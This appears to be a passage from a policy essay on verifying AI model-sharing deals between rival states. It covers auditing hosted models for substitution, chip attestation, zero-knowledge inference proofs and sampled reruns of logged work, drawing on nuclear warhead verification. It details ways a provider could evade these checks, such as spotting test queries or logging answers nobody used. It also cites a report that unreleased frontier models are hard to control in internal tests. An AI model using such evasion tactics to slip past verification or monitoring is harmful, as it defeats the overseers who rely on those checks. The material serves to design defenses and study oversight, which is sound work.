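Commercial customers already have this problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed. It could use a smaller model, skip some of the real model's layers, cut its reasoning time, or return a stored answer to a similar question. It could also quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware. A state could use any of these methods to withhold capability from a rival.

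The simple checks don't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models what they were. The models usually named their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and they usually claimed to be Llama when a hidden instruction told them to. Quantization barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. Programs trained to recognise a model's style of writing did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

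A checker also cannot rely on asking the same question twice and looking for identical answers. Cai and colleagues set hosted services and their own computers to always choose the likeliest next fragment of text, which should remove chance from the output. Across 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently.

### Comparing two sets of answers

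Statistical tests avoid this problem by comparing many answers at once. The checker collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and another from the hosted service. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set.

Gao and colleagues measured resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time.) Their test statistic is

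D = (average resemblance within set 1) + (average resemblance within set 2) − 2 × (average resemblance between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers share 6 tokens out of 50 on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also share 6 on average, then D = 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If they share only 5, then D = 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. To learn how large D can get by chance, Gao and colleagues drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times. They counted the service as different if its D was larger than 95% of those results.

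The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves. The prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and each answer was at most 50 tokens long. With ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time. It caught every swap between models from different families, but missed about a quarter of swaps within the Llama family.

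In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All the services from Perplexity, one of nine providers, failed. Its version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's as a completely different model would have been. All of Together AI's services passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company learned of the research only when it came out.)

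The audit was possible because Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the auditors could produce reference answers themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise assumes a reference model that the checker can run without limit. A state with only hosted access to a secret model has no reference copy to run, and would have little need for the hosted service if it did.

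The recipient could ask the sharer to place a sealed copy of the model in a data centre that both trust, and draw reference answers from it under supervision. An easier option is to use the service's own answers from the first week as the reference, since, as Gao and colleagues point out, the same test can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This would reveal a later swap, but not a model that the sharer had weakened from the start.

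The comparison becomes much more precise if the checker can see the numbers that a model computes internally. According to MATS, a research training programme, the method in *DiFR* (2025) can detect a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly from just two tokens of output. But Song notes that such methods suit a checker that has the weights, the full prompt and the random choices the model made. In a deal between rivals, only a third party could have all of these.

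### When only some of the answers are false

A provider can also use a substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on services that sent some requests to the full model and the rest to a quantized copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag a provider that used only the full model.

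Newer tests do better. In *KBF* (2026), the checker asks questions at the edge of what a model knows, where models differ most. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarm in 16 honest cases. It uses the developer's official service as the reference, which works when the suspect is a reseller, but in a sharing deal the suspect is the sharer, who runs or controls that service. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that can detect substitution with a few hundred requests when only 10% of answers are substituted. It met its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it needs a few minutes of scoring on the checker's own chips.

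How many requests would a recipient need? *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simple estimate. Let ε (epsilon) be the share of answers that come from a substitute, q the chance that such an answer gives itself away, and δ (delta) the risk of missing the cheating that the checker will accept. The checker then needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

requests. With δ at 5% and q at 20%, it needs 150 requests to catch substitution in 10% of answers, 1,500 for 1%, and 50,000 for 0.03%, the share of traffic affected by Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research. These figures are optimistic because honest answers sometimes look suspicious as well. In the paper's own control runs, up to 3% did, and a signal much weaker than that takes far more requests to find. How often a quantized answer gives itself away also depends on the model and on the question.

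A company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model saves the same money whatever the request is about, but a state sharing its model that wants to hold back one ability would interfere only with requests that use it. The recipient should therefore run most of its tests in the fields it cares about most and only a few on general topics. If half the requests about AI research get a weakened answer, 30 test requests on that subject are enough by the calculation above.

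The recipient also has to disguise its tests. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider that recognises test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Famous benchmarks are the easiest to recognise. Questions drawn at random from the recipient's real work are much harder to spot because they are the same questions it asks in ordinary use.

### Attestation

Instead of inferring the model from its answers, the recipient could ask the chip that runs it. An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which software or model it is running. It depends on a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that the owner of the computer can't look into or alter while it is working. A check would go roughly like this:

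1. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and publishes what others need to recognise its signature.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. That software computes the fingerprint of the weights.
3. The recipient sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. Without the random number, the sharer could replay an old statement.
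4. The recipient checks the signature and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so that the sharer can't pass its questions to another machine.

If all this works, the recipient knows that the answers it receives come from weights with a particular fingerprint. It can test the model once and then use attestation to confirm that later answers come from the same model.

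The protection needed for attestation doesn't slow a chip much. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. The protected chip produced 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time, and 15% fewer when handling a single request. A frontier model would need many chips to be attested together, which their experiment didn't cover.

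The drawback is that the recipient has to trust the chip's maker, including its keys and the low-level software it supplies. If the United States hosted a model for China on Nvidia chips, China would be relying on an American company, subject to American law, to vouch for the American government. Crypto AG's customers relied on a manufacturer in much the same way. The sharer also has the chips in its own building, where it can spend as much time and use as much equipment as it likes to attack them.

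Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that states use protected areas on chips to show that the model they evaluated is the one in use. But they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. An attacker that extracts a chip's secret key can sign whatever it wants. Chips that both countries helped design and inspect would partly address this problem, but nobody has built such a chip for AI.

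### Britain's inspection of Huawei's software

An attested fingerprint of software is useful only if the recipient knows what that software does. The recipient could ask for the source code, the human-readable text of the program. It would then have to show that this was the code in use, a problem Britain spent a decade on.

British telephone companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei in the 2000s, and the government worried that China might use it to spy or to cut off communications. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2016), but its staff had British security clearance and the government supervised their work. They could read Huawei's source code, which is more access than most buyers get.

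Before equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into binary code, a long string of ones and zeros that people can't easily read. To check that the binary on the equipment came from the source, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare the two binaries. But a compiler may insert the time of day or folder names, and another version of the same compiler may translate a line differently. Two builds of the same source can therefore differ in thousands of places even if nobody has tampered with either, and a planted change could be hidden among those differences. The comparison works only if the manufacturer has organised its work so that the same source always gives the same binary.

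The board couldn't properly verify that the source code under review was the code in Huawei's equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*. In principle, Huawei could have shown the inspectors a clean version and installed another. The same type of equipment could also run different builds in different parts of the network. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the government wanted all Huawei products in the country to have "repeatable builds", so that the centre could routinely check that the installed binary matched one built from the source it held.

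The board's March 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). Careless engineering kept the inspectors from finishing the comparison, much as deliberate concealment would have. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress in 2020 on matching source to binary but no overall improvement in software quality. By then the government had already decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to use parts that British officials couldn't vet.

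Britain had the equipment itself, a permanent staff, and a supplier that badly wanted to keep selling. A recipient with hosted access would have none of these. A recipient that held the weights would avoid Britain's worst difficulty, because weights aren't compiled and the file it fingerprints is the file it runs. But Britain's inspectors could read the code Huawei's programmers had written, whereas researchers can interpret only parts of what a frontier model's weights do.

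### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A recipient can use cryptography to check a hosted model without trusting the chip's maker. The sharer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends an answer with a proof that those weights produce that answer from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

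It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it. A simple case shows how it can work. Suppose a prover states that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication again takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and test whether

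A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes only three million. If the arithmetic works with remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. For a prime near two billion, about the size that some of these systems use, that is one chance in two billion. Running a language model consists largely of such multiplications. Proof systems apply related tricks to every step, and add others that let the checker do without the tables altogether.

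Until recently these proofs were far too slow. Gao and colleagues dismissed them in 2024, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. *DiFR* reports that a later system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

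In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which handles a Llama model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 processes about 110 tokens per second, or a request of 1,024 tokens in roughly nine seconds. The proof is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

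A Chinese recipient could use FlashProve without trusting Anthropic, because the code and specification are public and the recipient could write its own checking program. The team has also used a computer to verify the mathematical argument that false statements fail. But Pogorelec reports that this verification doesn't guarantee an exact match between the paper, the verified argument and the program that runs, a problem similar to the one Britain's inspectors faced.

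By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one most likely to follow the text so far. Solberg (2026) points out this limit in *Sable*, which presents a competing system. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. For the largest models Solberg tried, which have about 32 billion weights, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. A recipient that collected about 20,000 of them could reconstruct the weights, so a sharer that hosts its model to keep the weights secret couldn't use Sable as it stands.

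FlashProve and Sable both prove a slightly different computation from the one a provider normally runs. Chips usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. A proof needs arithmetic with one right answer, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's version ranks a different token as most likely than the original does at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's does so at about 14% for one model. These differences are often harmless. On two other models, Sable's version came within 1.7 points of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But an honest provider that serves the original model will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer. If the recipient wants proofs, it may have to accept the whole-number version, which is not exactly the model the sharer uses.

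With FlashProve-Next, Song tries to prove that an answer came from the original model by checking random samples of the calculation and allowing for rounding. At its standard setting, the system catches a provider that has done at least half of the calculation wrongly. Each sample then has at least an even chance of hitting a bad part, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2^105, which is small enough even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts. The system takes 105 samples of each of three kinds, 315 in all. To catch a provider that did only a tenth of the calculation wrongly, it would need 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Song has mostly tested it on small models, and one full proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

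A recipient can reduce the cost of any of these systems by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The sharer would record a fingerprint of each answer when sending it, and the recipient would later demand proofs of a random sample. If one answer in ten came from a substitute, 44 proofs would give a 99% chance of catching at least one such answer. If one in a hundred did, the same chance would require 459 proofs. Proving one answer in a hundred with FlashProve would add about 72% to the sharer's computing bill for the service, which is expensive, but a government that wants the deal could afford it.

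The three ways of checking a hosted model compare as follows.

| Method | What a pass supports | Whom the recipient must trust | Extra cost | Model size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The service behaves like the reference model | Whoever supplies the reference | Under $1 per audit | 70 billion weights |
| Attestation | A chip ran weights with this fingerprint | The chip's maker, and the chip's defences against its owner | 3% to 15% less output | 8 billion weights |
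| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this token | Nobody, if the mathematics and the checking program are sound | 72 to 94 times the chip time | 400 billion weights |

### A floor under the model's ability

Fingerprints, attestation and proofs let the recipient confirm that the model it tested is the one named in the agreement and, if the model is hosted, that the same model still answers its questions. The recipient's private tests then show the minimum that model can do. If the model repairs a software fault that took the recipient's best programmers a month, it has that ability, whatever the sharer intended. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not have shown it.

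These checks cannot show that no better model exists elsewhere, because the delivered model would have the same fingerprint and test scores either way, and every proof of its answers would still be valid.

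## Comparing the delivered model with the one the sharer uses

A recipient of an AI model could look at which model the sharer itself uses, just as a country that bought T-72 tanks from the Soviet Union could have learned a lot by seeing which version the Soviet army drove. If American agencies and laboratories do their own work with the model that the United States delivered to China, it is less likely to be a decoy, because their work would suffer every day if they had a better model and didn't use it. Under the sample agreement, the main trigger for the duty to share a model is the sharer's use of it, so the recipient also needs some way to find out what the sharer uses.

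The uses that would reveal most about which model the sharer has are secret. An agency that looks for security holes in Chinese software won't let Chinese inspectors read its requests. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, because an inspector may have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. American weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and Russian, British and Chinese scientists have built their own devices.

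### Recognising a warhead without seeing its design

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, and assigning an agreed number of warheads to each. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need inspectors to check individual objects. Otherwise a country could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the real warheads. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews the two main methods for checking them.

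The attribute method checks a few agreed properties against thresholds. For example, a device that Russian scientists demonstrated in 2009 checks whether an object contains plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this method is weak because the warhead's owner knows exactly which fakes will pass. If a warhead held 4 kilograms of plutonium, the owner could remove 1.9 and still meet the threshold. Similarly, a sharer that promises a minimum test score could deliver a weaker model than the one it uses and still keep the promise.

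With the template method, the inspector compares the whole object with a reference warhead. The device records the object's signature, usually the pattern of gamma rays it gives off, and checks it against the reference's signature. The pattern can be crude. According to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), one American system uses only 16 numbers, and technicians at the Pantex weapons plant have used its predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. Templates are harder to fool than attributes, but somebody has to store the reference signature, which is secret.

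Both methods need an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reveals only whether it passed a test, for example with a green or red light. The warhead's owner has reason to fear that the device will secretly leak the design, and the inspector has reason to fear that it has been rigged to show green for a dummy warhead.

### Who supplies the measuring device

Each side would also like to be the last to examine the device before it measures anything. If the owner goes last, it could tamper with the result, and if the inspector goes last, he could add a transmitter. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this:

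1. The two sides design the device together and allow no part that either of them doesn't fully understand.
2. The owner examines several identical copies and approves them.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy and then use it.

Suppose there are five copies of the model. The inspector picks one at random to use and another to take home, where he would find any tampering. If the owner doctors all five, the inspector will find out. The owner does best by doctoring two or three, which gives a 30% chance that the inspector uses a doctored copy and takes home a clean one. Taking home more copies reduces that chance.

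Britain and Norway tried joint design in 2009, when they built one prototype in each country to a shared plan, according to a presentation by the UK Government (2012). In the 1990s, the United States and Russia began work on attribute measurements for a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia. But Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms, and inspectors never used the measurements there.

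### A comparison that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that needs no information barrier, because no device ever measures the secret that the barrier would hide.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets while Bob isn't looking. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He learns that the cups held the same number of marbles without learning how many.

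If the cups really hold 30 and 20, Alice can put 70 and 80 in the buckets and hope that Bob pairs the 30 with the 70 and the 20 with the 80. Half the time he will pair them the other way and count 110 and 90. She has about a 3% chance of getting through five rounds.

For warheads, the marbles are neutrons and the buckets are detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics that anyone could hack, and the bubbles stay until somebody counts them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out these steps:

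1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead. It travels in a sealed container to the inspection site, as does the object that the owner wants to have accepted as a warhead.
2. Both sides agree on the number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing in the way of the beam, say 1,000.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to measure.
4. The owner knows how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through at each position. Where it expects 300 bubbles, it secretly prepares a pair of detectors that already contain 700.
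5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference and which goes behind the test object.
6. Both objects are put in the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If the objects match, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, give or take about 32 by chance. The inspector knew that number in advance, so she learns nothing about the design. If the test object lets through 350 neutrons instead of 300, its detector shows 1,050. The owner could start one detector with 650 bubbles to hide this, but the inspector might place that one behind the reference and count 950. The owner also has a reason not to cheat, because unusual counts reveal something about the object or about what the detectors contained beforehand.

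In a computer simulation, the three researchers replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead. They set the test to reject 5% of genuine objects. Repeating the test would resolve these errors. With this setting, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the share of fakes accepted below 1%.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) followed with a physical demonstration. The "warhead" was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind it. A matching pattern gave flat counts, as expected, and three altered patterns were unmistakably different. In a fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a genuine object would produce counts that unusual only about once in 77 tests. The paper suggests a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small. The experiment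 used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

They also worked out how often a cheat would get away with it. Suppose the owner presents n objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and prepares detectors to suit each one. The inspector assigns the detectors at random, so the genuine set ends up behind the reference with probability 1/n. If a mismatched object still passes with probability β (beta), the owner's chance of escaping is at most

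1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β at 10%, that is 19%. Further rounds reduce it.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were less enthusiastic about the practicalities in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that cryptographers reach near certainty by repeating a test many times, whereas a single neutron measurement could take hours. A small misalignment could leave traces of the warhead's outline in the counts, and a failed test would expose part of what the owner had put in the detectors. They did like the inspector's last-minute choice, which works with any kind of detector.

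### Where the genuine warhead comes from

Marleau and colleagues also stress that a perfect set of matches shows only that the objects are alike. If the inspector has no trustworthy reference, the objects could all be empty containers.

The usual solution is to choose the reference weapon, which specialists call a "golden warhead", at random from the warheads on deployed missiles. A country that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defence, and it can't fit real warheads only to the missiles inspectors will choose if it doesn't know which those are. Inspectors then have to keep the chosen warhead under seal, because every later comparison needs it and a switch would make all the results worthless.

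The golden warhead is trustworthy for the same reason that a sharer's everyday model would be: its owner depends on it.

### Rerunning a sample of the sharer's work

For AI, the easy and hard parts are reversed. A recipient that holds the delivered weights has a reference it can trust, because it knows what it received, but it doesn't know whether the requests the sharer produces for inspection come from real work.

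Scher and Thiergart describe a related check, in which inspectors rerun part of a data centre's declared work on computers that both sides trust. They have in mind a limit on the size of training runs. Adapted to the use of a model, the check could go like this:

1. The sharer gives the recipient the fingerprint of every declared model.
2. Whenever someone in a participating agency or laboratory uses a model, the system logs the full request, the answer, the model's fingerprint, the settings, and the seed (the starting number from which the computer generates its random choices).
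3. The system adds a secret random number to each entry, computes a fingerprint of the result, and sends only that code to the recipient. The entry is now sealed, because the sharer can't alter it without changing the code. The secret number stops the recipient from guessing a short request and checking whether the codes agree.
4. At the end of the week, the recipient picks some codes at random.
5. The sharer loads those entries into a jointly trusted computer, which confirms that they fit the codes and reruns them on the delivered model.
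6. The computer reports only "match" or "mismatch" for each entry, then erases it.

The jointly trusted computer is an information barrier, and the two governments could build and choose it using the Los Alamos procedure. They should treat any entry that the sharer refuses to load as a mismatch. If the sharer could withhold even 1% of entries as too sensitive, it would withhold the ones where it had used a better model.

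A prototype of the sealing step exists for warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which a state makes sealed declarations about its warheads and later proves facts about them without revealing the rest. The software combines hash functions, including a Russian standard one, so that neither country has to rely on the other's alone. The system has run only in simulation so far.

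Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers might one day replace the trusted computer. But in Song's system, for example, the person checking the proof sees the user's request and the visible answer, both of which an intelligence agency would have to hide.

### Small differences between chips

An honest rerun will often produce a different text because of the same rounding differences that rule out an exact comparison of a hosted model's answers. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the same model, given the same input 1,000 times and set to always choose the most likely next token, produced 80 different outputs. The order in which chips add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because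 each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ.

DiFR's method avoids this by not letting the model write a new answer. The checker feeds in the logged answer and asks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next, given the text so far and the same seed. The usual sampling procedure gives each candidate token i a total score

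z(i) = s(i) + T × r(i)

where s(i) is the model's own score for the token, r(i) is a random number that the seed determines, and T, the temperature, sets how much chance matters. The model picks the token with the highest total. The checker then calculates

gap = (highest z) − (z of the logged token)

The gap is zero when the two choices agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens in the experiments. If two tokens score 7.30 and 7.31, rounding might change which one is chosen, but the gap would be only 0.01. An answer from another model would contain many tokens with large gaps. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range that computers running the same model produce.

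With about 300 tokens, the method could tell a model from its 4-bit quantized copy almost perfectly. It needed more text when the original and the rerun used different kinds of chips. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every alteration the researchers tried. For a model with 30 billion weights, the method detected large alterations, but a slight rise in sampling temperature was hard to tell from the normal differences between chips.

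A much stronger model should be easy to detect because it would often choose different words. A lightly retrained version of the delivered model might be hard to detect, and none of the alterations in that test involved retraining. If the two governments used the same chips and software for the work and the reruns, special software could remove most of the noise. The reruns would take relatively little computing time, because a model often reads an existing answer three to five times as fast as it writes one.

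The log could also hold a record of the numbers the model computed internally. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes records that are small and tolerate differences between chips. But *DiFR* points out that such a record shows only that the model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A sharer could write an answer with a withheld model, run the text through the delivered one, and log a valid record. Comparing tokens catches this, provided the sharer can't choose the seed afterwards to suit the text. To prevent that, the system could calculate each seed from a number that the recipient supplied beforehand.

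### How many entries to check

Suppose a fraction f of the logged work used another model, and the recipient checks n entries at random. The chance that at least one of them exposes the other model is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of entries that used another model | 300 entries checked | 3,000 entries checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

A sample of 300 entries works as well for a log of a billion entries as for one of a million. Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection. A recipient that checks 300 entries a month has a 97% chance of catching discrepancies in 0.1% of entries within a year, though by then the sharer may have got what it wanted.

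These figures assume that the computer never makes a mistake. If it wrongly reported a mismatch for 1% of honest entries, an honest sharer would have a 95% chance of failing a check of 300 entries, the same as a sharer that had cheated on 1% of its work. With one false alarm per 100,000 entries, the honest sharer's risk would fall to 0.3%. Allowing so few false alarms would mean missing some small alterations. It would also rule out checking very short answers, because two quite different models may both reply "yes".

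A sharer could also dilute the log. Adding nine pointless requests for every real one would cut the withheld model's share of requests from 1% to 0.1%, and the recipient's chance of catching it from 95% to 26%. The best defence is to sample requests in proportion to the computation they used, as Song's system does. Suppose one request in 1,000 used a withheld model and took 100 times as much computation as each of the others. Those requests would account for about 9% of all computation, and 30 samples would have a 94% chance of catching at least one. Weighting helps much less if the sharer uses its best model for a single short but very important question.

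### Answers written only for the log

A simpler way for the sharer to cheat is to log answers that nobody used. An analyst sends a request to the withheld model and uses its answer, while the system sends the same request to the delivered model and logs that answer instead. Every rerun will match the log, because the delivered model did produce the logged answers.

A company has little reason to do this because, as Song notes, a provider that produces a valid calculation after the fact spends at least as much as it would on honest service. But a state that hides a better model is trying to keep a secret lead, not save money, and generating an extra answer per request is a small expense for that purpose.

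The recipient therefore needs the equivalent of taking a warhead from a deployed missile. British and Norwegian officials have practised "managed access", in which visitors without security clearance enter a sensitive site under agreed restrictions. Under similar restrictions, an inspector might choose a building and an hour at short notice. Staff would cover their screens except for the identifying code of the answer they were working on, which the inspector would copy down. The trusted computer could later confirm that this answer was in the log and came from the delivered model. Staff could still be using a better model in the next room, but hiding this would require running two systems in every office an inspector might visit, and many people would know about the deception.

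Much of this scheme remains a proposal.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of declared models | Ordinary software |
| Sealed log entries | Prototype for warhead declarations, none for AI logs |
| Comparing answers across chips | Published software, tested on models far smaller than the frontier |
| Jointly trusted computer | Proposal, with some experience from warhead devices |
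| Inspections where staff use the model | Exercises for nuclear sites, none for AI |

Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in 2024 and expected most verification methods to need years of research. The two governments could begin that research before they had a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged verification one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025), although they warned that a partner might plant a back door in anything the two sides built jointly.

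Even a finished system would cover only work that the sharer logs. If a secret laboratory uses a withheld model on computers outside the system, f is zero in the log that the recipient samples, so the recipient can't detect that use however many reruns it does. Compute accounting can narrow this gap, but only for chips that the recipient knows about. For example, if the logged work accounts for only 70% of the time that a data centre's chips were busy, the sharer has to explain the other 30%.

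## Looking for a stronger model that was not declared

If the sharer runs a withheld model on computers that keep no log for the recipient, the recipient has almost no chance of finding the model file, because it fits on a portable drive. The recipient can instead look for the chips and people needed to make the model, and for signs that somebody is using it.

### How far ahead an unreleased model can be

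*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, their public models would be a poor guide to the best American model.

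The article gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is unclear, and worried employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when that costs it money. So a sharer could have a stronger model than the one it shares for reasons unrelated to its rival. The sample agreement allows this if the sharer declares the model and leaves it unused.

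Neither company was hiding that it had better models. A government that had classified such a model would not let a mathematician publish results obtained with it, and could prosecute employees who spoke to reporters.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that they can miss a secret weapons programme if they check only what a state declares. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists were working towards a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, engineers were installing calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate the uranium a bomb needs. The United States had given up this method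 after the Second World War because it was so inefficient, and few outsiders thought to look for it.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. With help from a defector and American intelligence, they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it has to report more of its nuclear work, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and swab surfaces for dust that reveals past enrichment. More than 140 states have adopted the protocol. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools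 one by one. The dust samples have no obvious counterpart in AI, because a chip with erased memory carries no trace of the model it trained.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives two of the reasons: the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

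The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't get into the plant to prove it. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, by which time tens of thousands of people had worked on it.

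A recipient that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. It also could not rely on leaks to expose a hidden model, because the Soviet case shows that a big secret does not always get out in time.

### Following the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers, among other rules, a promise to share one's best models. To confirm that the sharer has no better model, the recipient would have to establish that the sharer's declared data centres run no large undeclared workloads and that the sharer has no undeclared data centres. Strict checks on only one of these would achieve little, because a sharer that means to cheat will do so where the checks are weaker.

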